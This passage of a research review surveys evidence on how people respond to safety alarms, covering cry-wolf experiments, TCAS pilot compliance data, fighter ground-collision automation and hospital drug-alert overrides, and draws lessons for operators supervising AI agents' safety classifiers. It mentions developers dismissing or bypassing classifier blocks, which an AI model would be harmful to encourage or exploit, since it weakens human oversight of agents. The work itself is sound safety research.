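The students who answered only some alarms generally answered a larger share than probability matching predicts. On average, they answered 20 per cent of alarms when 10 per cent were true and 66 per cent when half were true.

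Matching was much less common here than in the experiment by Bliss and colleagues. When 10 or 90 per cent of alarms were true, matching was hard to distinguish from an all-or-nothing strategy, because someone who matches also ignores or answers nearly everything. But even in the groups with 30, 50 or 70 per cent true alarms, only 17 of 34 students gave mixed responses. The students may have matched less because they had received feedback on 100 containers and then seen the monitor's exact record. An operator of an AI agent usually has neither and may be more inclined to match.

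Ignoring the alarms was also the best strategy for many of these students. Both mistakes carried the same penalty, so under the decision rule a student should respond only if more than half of the alarms are true. A student who faced 10 or 30 per cent true alarms scored the most by ignoring all of them. Students who faced fewer true alarms also completed more chemical orders. The cry-wolf effect in this experiment was therefore largely a sensible response to the points system. If the penalty for a missed hazard had been 100 times that for a needless stop, the same behaviour would have been disastrous, and the experiment cannot show whether the students would have changed it.

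Manzey and colleagues draw two conclusions about alarms that nobody can check. If most alarms are false but a miss would be far worse than a false alarm, operators should have binding orders to respond every time, as airline pilots do with resolution advisories. If more than half of the alarms are true, the machine may as well respond by itself, because people will comply almost every time. The second recommendation depends on how harmful a needless response is. If a needless shutdown is as harmful as the hazard, shutting down is only narrowly justified when 60 per cent of alarms are true.

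### When people can check

In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 80 students a button for checking the monitor's output. The button opened a coloured image of the heat inside the container, which always showed whether the monitor was right. Each check took about eight seconds, during which the student could not order chemicals.

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. In every group with up to 70 per cent true alarms, checking was the most common response. Of the 32 students in the 10 and 30 per cent groups, none ignored 90 per cent of the alarms, and only two ignored more than half in the second block. Students in the 10 per cent group went on checking almost every alarm, although nine in ten checks confirmed that nothing was wrong. The experimenters had expected students to check most when half of the alarms were true and to stop checking when nearly all were false.

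Checking improved decisions most when the alarms were poor. The next table compares the share of alarms that students handled correctly with the highest share possible without checking, which comes from either answering every alarm or ignoring every alarm.

| Share of alarms that were true | Best possible without checking | Achieved when students could check |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% correct | 98% correct |
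| 30% | 70% | 95% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% |
| 90% | 90% | 87% |

Students with the least reliable alarms made the best decisions, because they checked the most. Those in the 90 per cent group did slightly worse than they would have done by complying with every alarm.

The extra checking took time from the other task. In the three groups with at most 50 per cent true alarms, students placed about 61 orders per block, compared with 75 in the first experiment. At 1.5 points an order, they lost about 21 points. Manzey and colleagues describe the behaviour at the lowest rates of true alarms as "over-checking", but a rough calculation supports this only for the 10 per cent group. Those students faced about 42 alarms per block, and checking corrected about three wrong decisions, which gained them 13 points over ignoring every alarm. In the 30 per cent group, checking corrected about twelve decisions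 and gained 47 points. If both groups lost about 21 points from missed orders, checking left the 10 per cent group about 8 points worse off and the 30 per cent group about 26 points better off.

Checking was harder in the third experiment, where 60 students had to inspect both temperature and pressure, which took about 14 seconds. They checked a little less often, but the overall pattern stayed the same, and only three ignored more than 80 per cent of alarms.

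Extra work had a larger effect than slower checks. In the fourth experiment, another 60 students had the original eight-second check but also had to exchange coolant between tanks by opening and closing valves in a fixed order. Students in the 10 per cent group now ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90 per cent. In the 70 per cent group, students now obeyed most alarms without checking. Checking remained the most common response only in the 30 and 50 per cent groups. Busy students therefore relied more on what they already knew about the alarm, obeying reliable alarms and ignoring unreliable ones without checking. Manzey and colleagues cite earlier experiments with similar results. In one, extra work strengthened the cry-wolf effect, and in two others it made people comply more with decision aids that were right 60 to 70 per cent of the time.

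Students in all three experiments also checked more readily when the alternative was to ignore an alarm than when it was to obey one. A person is equally uncertain about an alarm that is true 30 per cent of the time and one that is true 70 per cent of the time, and students lost as many points for ignoring a true alarm as for obeying a false one. Yet even the busy students in the fourth experiment checked significantly more when alarms were true 30 per cent of the time. They may have felt that missing a real problem in a chemical plant would be worse than responding to a false alarm. Or people may find it easier to excuse a mistake they made by following a machine than one they made by ignoring it.

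These results are the best laboratory evidence for showing operators the reasons for a stop, but they come from experiments with a perfect check, in which any student who opened the heat image knew the answer. A developer who reads over a blocked command learns very little. Manzey and colleagues leave open how much a check must reduce uncertainty to have the effect they found. Replaying the command on an isolated copy of the system would be closer to the heat image, but it could take much longer than 14 seconds.

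The workload finding probably carries over better. A developer supervising several agents has less time for each stop, much like the students with a third task. If most past stops were false, the developer may start dismissing them unread, even when good evidence is one click away.

### Effects of false alarms when the alarm is silent

In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001), students judged a visual display in a simulated production task that included a warning light. In some conditions the light carried no useful information. The students partly learned to discount it, but they kept responding to it throughout the experiment and found it hardest to ignore when it was built into the display they were judging.

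Meyer suggested from these results that trust in a warning system may have two separate parts, compliance when it warns and reliance when it is silent. He developed the distinction in 2004 in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. On this account, false alarms should reduce compliance, because they make warnings less believable, and misses should reduce reliance, because they make silence less believable. If the two parts are fully independent, a safeguard that often stops harmless work but never misses a hazard should not make people watch more closely while it is silent.

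Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 undergraduates. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The student had to press a key whenever the gauge left its permitted range, a failure that happened in 40 of the 80 trials. One group worked without help, and a second had a spoken alert that was always right. In the third group, the alert caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. In the fourth, it never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

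Misses had the predicted effect. When the miss-prone alert sounded, students always agreed with it and responded in about 0.4 seconds, as fast as those with the perfect alert. When it was silent, they watched the gauge themselves, which made their joystick work worse but let them catch 95 per cent of the failures the alert missed.

False alarms did more damage. Students with the false-alarm-prone alert took about 1.7 seconds to respond to a true alert, apparently because they read the gauge first, and they still wrongly agreed with 35 per cent of the false ones. They distinguished failures from normal readings less accurately than students who had no alert at all. They also performed badly at the joystick task, even before any alert had sounded. Their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 in the group with misses and between 98 and 131 in the other two. The difference from the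 group with misses may be due to chance, but the false-alarm group was clearly worse than the group with the perfect alert. The false-alarm-prone alert never missed a failure, so the students had no need to watch the gauge while it was silent. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance.

The same laboratory had seen signs of this earlier. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the gaze of people flying simulated drones with an alert that was either perfect or 60 per cent reliable, with errors that were either false alarms or misses. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms drew people's eyes toward the instruments the alert monitored and away from their other tasks, but the experiment was too small for a firm conclusion.

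The joystick result may have a more innocent explanation. Students who glanced at the gauge early may have been preparing for the alert, which sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation but note that these students then took longer to decide, when preparation should have made them faster. The delay does not rule it out, because the gauge was moving and the students had to read it again. Each group also had only eight students, and the researchers excluded one student for very poor tracking.

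Manzey and colleagues found no such spillover from false alarms to green lights. In one group in their second experiment, nine in ten alarms were false and 2 per cent of green lights were wrong, yet students left the green lights unchecked. In the group where 7 per cent of green lights were wrong, students checked about 40 per cent of them. A few misses therefore affected reliance on the green lights much more than many false alarms did. But the design could not separate the two effects well, because the groups with the most false alarms also had the most reliable green lights.

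The evidence therefore supports the distinction between compliance and reliance but does not settle whether they are fully independent. A loss of reliance may also be more useful with AI agents than it was in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, where watching during silence was wasted effort because the alert never missed anything. Anthropic's classifier does miss some dangerous actions, so an operator who keeps some watch while it is silent may catch a real hazard, provided they can recognise it.

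### Obeying a robot that has made mistakes

People sometimes obey a machine they have good reason to doubt. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues studied this with a staged fire. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, volunteers followed a machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read an article. They did not know the purpose of the study, or that a hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some of them, the robot went into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the conference room.

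The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit in red, pointing toward an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had entered through was marked with exit signs. All 26 volunteers in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had watched it make mistakes a few minutes earlier.

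The researchers also tested more obvious robot failures, but with few participants, since the whole study had only 42. In one variant, the robot stopped moving on the way to the room and an experimenter announced that it had broken down, yet people still followed it in the emergency. In another, it pointed toward a dark room blocked by furniture. Participants questioned these directions, but some followed them anyway, and most did not leave the way they had come in. That last result is weaker than it may sound, because it would also count anyone who waited beside the robot.

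Georgia Tech reports that the researchers had expected the opposite. In their earlier simulations, which had no realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had already made mistakes. The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under the time pressure of an emergency. If so, surveys and calm simulations will underestimate how readily people obey a machine in a crisis.

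But several features of the experiment made obedience likely. When participants arrived, the experimenters told them to follow the robot, so some may simply have kept following instructions. The familiar way out also led through a smoke-filled hallway, which gave even people who doubted the robot a reason to try another exit. And a robot getting lost on the way to a conference room is weak evidence that it cannot find a fire exit. The numbers are also small. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow a robot that had made mistakes, all the people in a group of 13 would follow it about one time in eighteen.

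Later work in the same line of research addresses some of these limits. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) accepts that people tend to overtrust such robots, but explains that a convincing sham emergency is hard to create because participants know they are in an experiment. Virtual reality lets researchers stage more threatening scenes, though participants still know the danger is not real.

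Other people also affect whether someone follows a robot. In the original study, no crowd was heading for a different exit. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) simulated an emergency in which a crowd of animated figures went one way while the robot pointed another. Participants were more likely to follow the robot when it explained its directions. In a simulation reported in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), most people followed the crowd instead of the robot. The same paper describes a physical experiment in which robots stand along an escape route and each points to the next. It has had nearly 70 participants so far, and the researchers plan to test what people do when the robots change their directions midway or when actors ignore them.

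The perfect obedience found in 2016 therefore does not hold when people can see others doing something else. A developer who would otherwise accept an AI safeguard's block may likewise retry the request after reading on a forum that everyone else does. None of the evacuation studies tests this, and a forum puts much less pressure on people than a running crowd.

People followed a faulty robot in one study but ignored faulty alarms in the others. The experiments differed mainly in what people had learned and what else they could do. Students in the control room saw hundreds of containers, knew exactly how often the monitor was wrong, and had other paid work waiting. People in the smoke had seen the robot fail once, at a different task, and had no better source of information. Repeated blocks from a coding agent's classifier resemble the alarm experiments, while a sudden order to shut down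 an entire AI system would resemble the robot study. The same operator might therefore dismiss a familiar classifier and obey an unfamiliar emergency order, regardless of which deserved more trust.

### Differences between the laboratory and real operations

Alarms in the laboratory are far more frequent than most real stops. Students in the control-room experiments received about 42 to 72 alarms per 100 containers, or two to four a minute. In the earlier worked example with 1 dangerous action in 1,000, Anthropic's classifier stopped about 1 action in 200. A person who gets an alarm every 20 seconds quickly learns how reliable it is and has a routine for it. An operator who gets one a week has to remember what it means, and may find it more worrying. The lowest predictive value in these experiments was 10 per cent, while the predictive value of a classifier that guards against very rare hazards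 could fall to 2 per cent.

Students in the control-room experiments lost two points toward a bonus of at most €8 or €15 for each wrong decision, whether they had missed a fault or reworked a sound container. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that these small, equal penalties may have led students to ignore more alarms than they would in a real plant. But responding to an alarm took only a click or two, whereas real responses often involve a lot of work, so students may instead have complied more readily than real operators would.

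Nobody's career was at risk in these experiments either. A student who stopped production needlessly did not have to explain it to a manager, and one who missed a fault did not face an inquiry. In a workplace, a developer with a deadline has a reason to override the system, while an employee who expects blame for any accident has a reason to comply with everything, even stops that are plainly wrong.

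Most of the participants were students and had at most a short practice session. Experts may respond better because they know other signs of a hazard and can tell some false alarms from true ones. The students in the first control-room experiment had no way to do this. But that knowledge could also make experts too confident in their own judgement, and an experiment with novices cannot show which effect is stronger. Many users of AI agents are not trained supervisors, so in this respect they may resemble the students more than pilots or plant operators do.

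The alarms were also simpler than an AI safeguard. The control-room monitor showed a red or green light, and the alert in the joystick experiment was a single spoken word. A language model that refuses a request can give reasons, and the user can argue with it, rephrase the request or take it to another model. Students in these experiments could not switch the alarm off or take their work elsewhere, so the results cover only overriding, not how often people would circumvent a safeguard that annoys them.

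## Flight records and pilot surveys

Airline pilots have the training and face the high stakes that these experiments lacked, and they may go years without an order from the collision avoidance system. EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for the safety of air navigation, has studied their responses using both radar recordings and a survey. The survey answers suggest that pilots fail to follow about one order in nine. In the radar recordings, they failed to follow between 45 and 62 per cent of orders, depending on how and when the response is scored.

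### How TCAS issues an order

TCAS tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, radio devices that report an aircraft's altitude. *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), a guide by EUROCONTROL and IATA, the airlines' trade association, describes what happens when two aircraft converge. TCAS first gives a traffic advisory, which tells the pilots to look for the other aircraft and prepare for an order. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. A voice announces the order, and the cockpit instruments show which vertical speeds are safe. TCAS never orders a turn. It reassesses the danger every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse the order until it announces that the conflict is over.

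If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems exchange data and choose opposite directions, which works only if neither crew flies against its order. In the Überlingen collision of 2002, one crew descended against an order to climb while the other was obeying an order to descend. However, in 84 per cent of encounters in EUROCONTROL's radar data, only one aircraft received an order, either because the other had no TCAS or because a manoeuvre by one was enough.

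The pilot has 5 seconds to start responding and should then accelerate up or down at a quarter of gravity. From level flight, it takes about 3 more seconds to reach the usual vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. With 15 seconds' warning, an aircraft flown this way moves about 210 feet up or down before it is closest to the other aircraft. If the pilot starts after 10 seconds instead of 5, it moves only about 85 feet.

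TCAS does not account for air traffic control's instructions, so it often issues orders when the controllers have made no mistake. For example, one aircraft may be climbing quickly toward its assigned altitude while another flies level 1,000 feet above that altitude. TCAS projects the climb forward, predicts a collision and orders the climbing aircraft to level off. Many of these orders are probably false alarms, because the aircraft would have levelled off anyway. But if the other aircraft is also changing altitude, the pilots cannot be sure that its crew will level off where they should.

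Pilots must follow the order even if a controller has told them to do something else, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or nearby terrain take priority. The rule is fixed, and pilots can observe when an exception applies.

### What the radar recordings show

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) analyses a year of radar data from the busiest European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. The orders, called resolution advisories (RAs), were rare. *What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), an article on the study's first edition, gives a rate of one for every 6,567 flight hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one about every eight years.

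The researchers analysed 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds, because shorter ones may end before a pilot can respond. They could not score 144 of these, which only told pilots to avoid certain vertical speeds, because the radar messages did not include the limits. They scored the rest in two ways. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed at a fixed time after the advisory with the speed the advisory required. Method B checks whether the vertical speed has changed enough in the right direction, after allowing 5 seconds for the pilot to react and more time for the aircraft to change speed.

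| Response | Method A, 8 seconds | Method A, 12 seconds | Method B, 8 seconds | Method B, 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak or no response | 24% | 17% | 40% | 34% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 11% | 4% | 11% |
| Advisories scored | 1,032 | 875 | 894 | 803 |

The widely quoted figure of 38 per cent comes from Method A at 8 seconds. The first edition, published in October 2020, used only this method and covered 1,184 advisories. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, reported the figure. The international associations of pilots and air traffic controllers repeated it in *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, along with the finding that pilots flew in the opposite direction to 34 per cent of orders. Experts then questioned whether pilots could always respond as quickly as Method A required. The second edition added Method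 B. It also removed duplicate records, which left the 38 per cent figure almost unchanged.

The samples in the table differ, apparently because the overall rates for Method B leave out level-off orders that lasted less than 16 seconds. This does not explain the gap between the methods at 8 seconds. In another breakdown in the study, which covers all 1,029 climb, descend and level-off orders, the share counted as followed is 38 per cent under Method A and again 55 per cent under Method B.

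The methods differ most in which responses they class as opposite to the order. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS orders it to level off. A pilot who reacts after 5 seconds and slows the climb as the standard assumes will still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute after 8 seconds. Method B counts this as following the order, while Method A does not and may class it as opposite. Method A classed 42 per cent of responses to orders to stop climbing as opposite at 8 seconds, 22 per cent at 12 and 14 per cent at 16, so most of these pilots were probably reacting late rather than defying the order.

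Michalski and Drozdowski think that Method A may count too many opposite responses, but they want onboard recordings to settle which method is better. IATA now recommends Method B to airlines. The two methods also nearly agree at 12 seconds, so about 55 per cent is a better estimate of full compliance than 38. By Method B, another 31 per cent of pilots responded too weakly at 8 seconds and 4 per cent too strongly, so about nine in ten at least moved in the ordered direction.

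### Which orders pilots follow

Compliance depended heavily on the type of order. Under Method B, pilots had followed 63 per cent of level-off orders at 8 seconds, compared with 31 per cent of orders to climb or descend. Pilots made no measurable response to 23 per cent of climb and descend orders and 4 per cent of level-off orders.

The level-off orders are probably the most often unnecessary, but obeying them also disrupts the flight least, because a pilot approaching an assigned altitude was going to level off soon anyway. This also makes the compliance rate hard to interpret. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common belief that pilots delay their response until they reach the altitude the controller assigned. A pilot who ignored the order and levelled off as planned could look the same on radar as one who obeyed it.

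A climb or descend order can require a pilot to leave an assigned altitude. Of the 38 aircraft flying level when they received one, only two followed it fully within 8 seconds, and 24 did not respond at all. The sample is small, and the researchers did not investigate why. But the result fits the idea that pilots comply more readily when an order matches what they already planned to do.

Pilots who had not responded to a climb or descend order after 8 seconds rarely did so soon afterward. In 41 of these cases, the order was still active at 12 seconds, and by then only one aircraft had begun to move in the ordered direction. Slow reactions therefore cannot explain most of these cases. The pilots may have decided not to comply, or they may not have understood the order. Radar data cannot show which, and may miss very small changes in vertical speed.

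Airline pilots fully followed 59 per cent of orders, as measured by Method B, compared with 40 per cent for pilots of business aircraft. Compliance differed little between aircraft types, or between aircraft registered inside and outside the European safety system. Pilots did not do much better when the danger increased. TCAS strengthened or reversed its first order in about 30 cases, and pilots did not follow the new order correctly in over half of them.

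The radar data also show aircraft whose TCAS could not issue orders. Pilots can select a mode that gives traffic advisories but no resolution advisories. Over two weeks, 696 of 122,068 airline flights, or 0.6 per cent, used this mode for at least 5 minutes at or above 10,000 feet. Michalski and Drozdowski believe that most of these crews selected it by mistake, while some cases were probably technical faults. They excluded lower altitudes because pilots sometimes choose this mode on purpose during parallel approaches, to avoid unwanted orders about an aircraft they are watching. The study therefore does not show how common this form of circumvention is. TCAS was off, broken or not installed on another 1.4 per cent of flights.

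### Does following the order increase separation?

Michalski and Drozdowski compared the vertical distance between aircraft at their closest point. They included only encounters in which the aircraft passed within 1,000 feet vertically and one nautical mile horizontally of each other, and left out aircraft that received more than one order.

| Response to a climb or descend order (Method B) | Average vertical separation | Encounters |
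|---|---|---|
| Followed | 459 feet | 7 |
| Too weak | 336 feet | 3 |
| No response | 281 feet | 26 |
| Opposite direction | 99 feet | 2 |

These averages combine the study's separate results for climb and descend orders. In the closest encounter, a pilot did not respond to a climb order and the aircraft passed 24 feet apart vertically. The pattern is consistent with the orders working, but seven followed orders are too few to measure the benefit. The study also did not estimate how close each pair would have come without TCAS. Pilots may also respond differently in encounters that start more dangerously.

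Following level-off orders showed no clear benefit. Among pilots ordered to stop climbing, those who followed the order passed an average of 615 feet from the other aircraft, compared with 872 feet for those whom Method A classed as flying the opposite way. The researchers warn against concluding that disobedience is safer. Most of the "opposite" responses were late, and the aircraft had usually been due to level off 1,000 feet apart. The selection of encounters may also skew the comparison, because it leaves out any pilot who obeyed at once and passed more than 1,000 feet from the other aircraft.

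Michalski and Drozdowski nonetheless conclude that their results confirm that complying improves safety. Elsewhere they say the study is not well suited to determining directly whether incorrect responses reduce safety, which fits the small samples better. The case for complying depends more on IATA and EUROCONTROL, which estimate that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about five and judge that the pilot's response affects how well TCAS performs more than anything else does.

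### What pilots say about orders they did not follow

Radar shows what an aircraft did but not why. To learn the reasons, EUROCONTROL and IATA ran an online survey of pilots, covering the five years to around the start of 2017. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, an online summary, 3,800 pilots replied. About 36 per cent had received at least one resolution advisory in that period, and 15 per cent of those had been involved in a case where the crew did not follow the advisory as ordered. Because some pilots had received several, the analysts also estimated that about 11 per cent of advisories were not followed.

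The most common reason, given in 45 per cent of these cases, was that the pilots had seen the other aircraft or were avoiding it themselves. Another 15 per cent said the order ended before they could respond, and 11 per cent said they were too close to the ground. Only 5 per cent said they did not trust TCAS, according to Blajev and Drozdowski's presentation of the results, *TCAS RA not followed*. By the pilots' own accounts, therefore, the cry-wolf effect does not seem to be a major reason for ignoring an order, and more often they thought they had better information.

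The analysts accepted about 38 per cent of the reasons as potentially legitimate. These included danger from terrain, other warnings that took priority, false orders, and orders that were too short. They did not accept seeing the other aircraft as a reason. IATA and EUROCONTROL explain that the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one TCAS is responding to, or may not be the only one. A pilot can therefore feel they have verified the order by looking out of the window, keep well clear of the aircraft they see, and still fly toward the real threat.

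A pilot who correctly identifies the other aircraft still cannot be sure what its crew will do. *TCAS RA Survey* describes an encounter in November 2011 in which the crew of a Finnair Boeing 757 ignored a climb order and continued to descend. They reported that they could see the other aircraft the whole time. The other crew had obeyed their first order, but TCAS had to reverse it because the Finnair aircraft was still descending, so they had to fly a second manoeuvre at short notice.

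Some pilots who rely on sight are probably right that there is no danger. According to Blajev and Drozdowski, 46 per cent of the orders that pilots did not follow came below 3,000 feet above the ground, compared with 14 per cent of those they followed. Near an airport, pilots may already be watching the aircraft ahead or on a parallel approach. The survey did not measure how many of these judgements were correct. A mistaken judgement could cause a collision, while obeying an unnecessary order usually means a brief change of altitude or a second approach, so under the decision rule a pilot would have to be almost certain that there is no danger before ignoring the order.

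The radar data do not support the idea that visibility explains most non-compliance. Only about 3 per cent of the orders scored in that study occurred below roughly 3,000 feet. Above 29,000 feet, aircraft approach each other faster and pilots are less likely to see each other in time. By Method A, pilots followed only 11 of 68 climb and descend orders there (16 per cent), compared with 24 per cent at all altitudes. The survey may overrepresent encounters near airports, either because pilots remember them better or because the pilots who replied had more of them.

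### Why the survey and the radar disagree

The survey's estimate of 11 per cent is far below the 45 per cent that the radar study classed as not fully followed using Method B, but this doesn't mean that pilots lied. Pilots in the survey said they had instead not manoeuvred or had gone the opposite way in 52 per cent of the cases, and had responded too weakly or too strongly in 48 per cent. Applying these shares to the 11 per cent allows a rough comparison with the radar results.

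| Type of failure | Survey, share of all orders | Radar, Method B at 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| No response or opposite direction | about 6% | about 10% |
| Too weak or excessive | about 5% | about 35% |

The two sources differ by less than a factor of two on outright failures to comply. Most of the gap comes from pilots who responded but climbed or descended at the wrong rate. A pilot who climbed at 1,000 feet per minute instead of 1,500 may remember obeying the order, and may never learn otherwise unless the airline reviews the flight data. Asking people whether they complied is therefore a poor way to detect partial compliance.

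The groups also differ, since the survey covered pilots in some 90 countries who chose to reply, while the radar study covered every order recorded in one busy region in a later period. The survey counted orders that ended too soon to follow, but the radar study left most of these out. The radar data has errors too, because the tracking software updates only every 4 seconds and estimates the vertical speed. An order may have begun a few seconds before the radar received it, giving the pilot slightly more time to respond than the scoring accounts for.

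The same problem would arise with AI agents. Developers asked whether they obey a safeguard's stops may remember the blocks they deliberately bypassed but forget the times they let an agent finish a step before stopping it. Usage logs would record both, but not the reasons. The gap between surveys and records will probably differ in size from the gap for pilots, because a hard block on an AI agent takes effect at once and leaves less room for a weak response than an order a pilot must carry out by hand.

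More recent public monitoring mostly covers how often orders occur. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss aviation authority FOCA, says that reports of orders were stable from 2022 to 2024 but higher than in earlier years, possibly because more aircraft now use transponders, which lets TCAS detect more of them. IATA's *Data Sharing Program* (2024) gives a rate of 0.07 orders per 1,000 flights in the Middle East and North Africa from April 2022 to March 2024. Neither publishes a compliance rate. IATA planned to add Method B measures to its shared airline database in 2025, and these could eventually show whether compliance has improved. Airlines already assess their own crews but typically do not share the results, according to Drozdowski and Michalski.

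### Air traffic controllers and false alerts

TCAS orders are too rare for pilots to learn from experience how often they are false. Air traffic controllers get alerts much more often. Their radar software warns them when two aircraft may come too close, and they decide whether to redirect one. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined 495 of these alerts in the United States to see whether false ones had made controllers ignore real ones.

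About 45 per cent of the alerts were false, with rates at individual control centres ranging from 28 to 58 per cent. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored more of the true ones or responded more slowly. Controllers had often redirected an aircraft before the alert went off.

Controllers can check an alert because their screens show both aircraft. This fits the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, in which the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared when students could check the alarm. The false alerts may also have been too few to cause the effect. About 42 per cent of alerts were true even at the worst centre, and Getty and colleagues found that people still responded quickly when 39 per cent of warnings were true. The study therefore offers little reassurance about an AI safeguard whose stops are right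 only 2 or 17 per cent of the time, especially if the operator cannot see what triggered them.

### A system that takes the controls

The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System that does not depend on the pilot's response. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override the system but complies by doing nothing, whereas on most aircraft a pilot must act to comply with TCAS.

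Its designers set three priorities in strict order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last because fighter pilots often fly low and fast on purpose, and would not accept a system that kept interrupting them. The system therefore waits until after a pilot would normally have pulled up. This reduces false alarms but leaves little margin for error in the map or the predicted path.

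The Air Force introduced the system in 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots. Some had lost consciousness during hard manoeuvres and could not have obeyed a warning. These saves are strong evidence that automatic action can succeed where a warning would fail, but calculating a compliance rate would require a count of every activation, including needless ones and those that pilots overrode.

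Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, studied why test pilots came to trust the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS). The pilots valued that it did not activate needlessly and that its recovery manoeuvre was similar to the one they would have flown. Training that demonstrated the system's reliability also helped. In a separate survey of 142 fighter pilots, Lyons and colleagues found that trust also depended on the pilot's own characteristics, experience with the system and the situation. Most of the F-16 pilots later interviewed for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) accepted the system but remained somewhat sceptical, and news of the pilots it had saved increased their trust. These studies measured attitudes, which may not predict what a pilot does during an activation.

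An AI safeguard could also act by itself and try to avoid interrupting legitimate work, but it would be harder to build one that waits until the last moment. The aircraft system can calculate how much time is left to pull up because the terrain is fixed and mapped. A safeguard for an AI agent often has to predict from a command whether harm will follow, and if the agent deletes a database, the data may be impossible to recover.

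## Records of overrides in hospitals, web browsers and factories

Clinicians, web users and factory workers encounter safeguards far more often than pilots do, and the safeguards usually interrupt ordinary work they want to finish. Clinicians override most drug alerts. In 2013, web users clicked through 7 to 70 per cent of security warnings, depending on the browser and the type of warning. Safety specialists and others in German metalworking firms estimated in 2004 that workers had disabled more than a third of machine guards, at least temporarily.

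### Drug alerts in hospitals

When a clinician enters a prescription, hospital software can check it against the patient's other drugs, allergies and age, and show an alert if it detects a risk. Many alerts are soft stops. According to *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, these usually require only an acknowledgement before the clinician can continue. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, which found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 per cent of drug safety alerts.

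Override rates have stayed high since then. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes a hospital where 92,272 orders produced 7,098 drug-interaction alerts, and clinicians overrode 92 per cent of the alerts. The paper cites early studies with override rates of 58, 88 and 95 per cent, and recent ones with rates of 91, 94 and 96 per cent.

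Clinicians often have good reason to override alerts. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts* cites a systematic review in which prescribing alerts had low predictive value because many were not clinically relevant. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* adds poor alert content and repetition as reasons. An alert can also be correct but useless, for example when two drugs do interact but the doctor already knows this and is monitoring the patient's blood. The laboratory experiments did not include this kind of alert, because each alarm was simply true or false.

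Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) warn in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* that too many alerts could lead doctors to override important ones as well as unimportant ones.

The override rate cannot show whether this is happening. In the hospital with 7,098 alerts, clinicians accepted about 570. Suppose that 5 per cent of the alerts, or 355, warned of a danger that required action. The 570 accepted alerts could have included all 355, in which case clinicians made no serious mistake, or none of them, in which case clinicians overrode every dangerous alert. The override rate would be 92 per cent either way. To tell these cases apart, someone has to examine each override and judge whether it was appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats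 the override rate and the appropriateness of overrides as separate questions.

Alerts can also be useful even if clinicians override most of them. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* cites research that associates drug alerts with a 22 per cent decrease in prescription errors. Some clinicians may remember an alert and avoid prescribing the same drug combination next time. No alert appears in those cases, so the override rate doesn't reflect this benefit.

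### A trial of a nearly hard stop

In a randomised trial published in 2010, Strom and colleagues tested what happens when clinicians cannot simply dismiss an alert. The trial concerned orders that combined warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect and can lead to serious bleeding. The researchers assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia to two groups. For one group, the software blocked these orders. Clinicians could get past the block only by taking extra steps, usually calling the pharmacy, so the researchers called it a "nearly hard stop". The other group followed standard practice.

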